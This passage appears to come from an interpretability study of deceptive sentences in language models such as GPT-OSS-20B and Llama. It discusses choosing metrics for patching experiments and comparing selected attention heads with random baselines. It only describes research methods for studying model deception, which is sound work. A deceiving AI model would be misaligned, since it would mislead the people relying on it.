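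The choice of metric can make the same patch look important or negligible. Raising an answer's probability from 0.0001 to 0.001 increases its log-probability by 2.3 but will almost never change what the model writes. Raising it from 0.45 to 0.55 increases the log-probability by only 0.2 but can reverse a choice between two answers. Quirke found that steering along a subspace raised the log-probability of the intended answer by 0.222 without changing the order of the answers on difficult items. For commitments, the most relevant metric is the outcome of resampled continuations, because that is how the researcher established the commitment.

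Any selected set of heads also needs to be compared with several random sets of the same size from the same layers, on data not used to select it. Gandikota and colleagues ranked heads on 200 pairs, chose the size of the set on another 100 and reported results on 500 more. Without random sets, researchers can easily mistake a model's general fragility for a mechanism. In GPT-OSS-20B, intervening on random heads reduced the per-token probability of the deceptive sentence by 31.4%, slightly more than intervening on the selected heads did in the Llama model.
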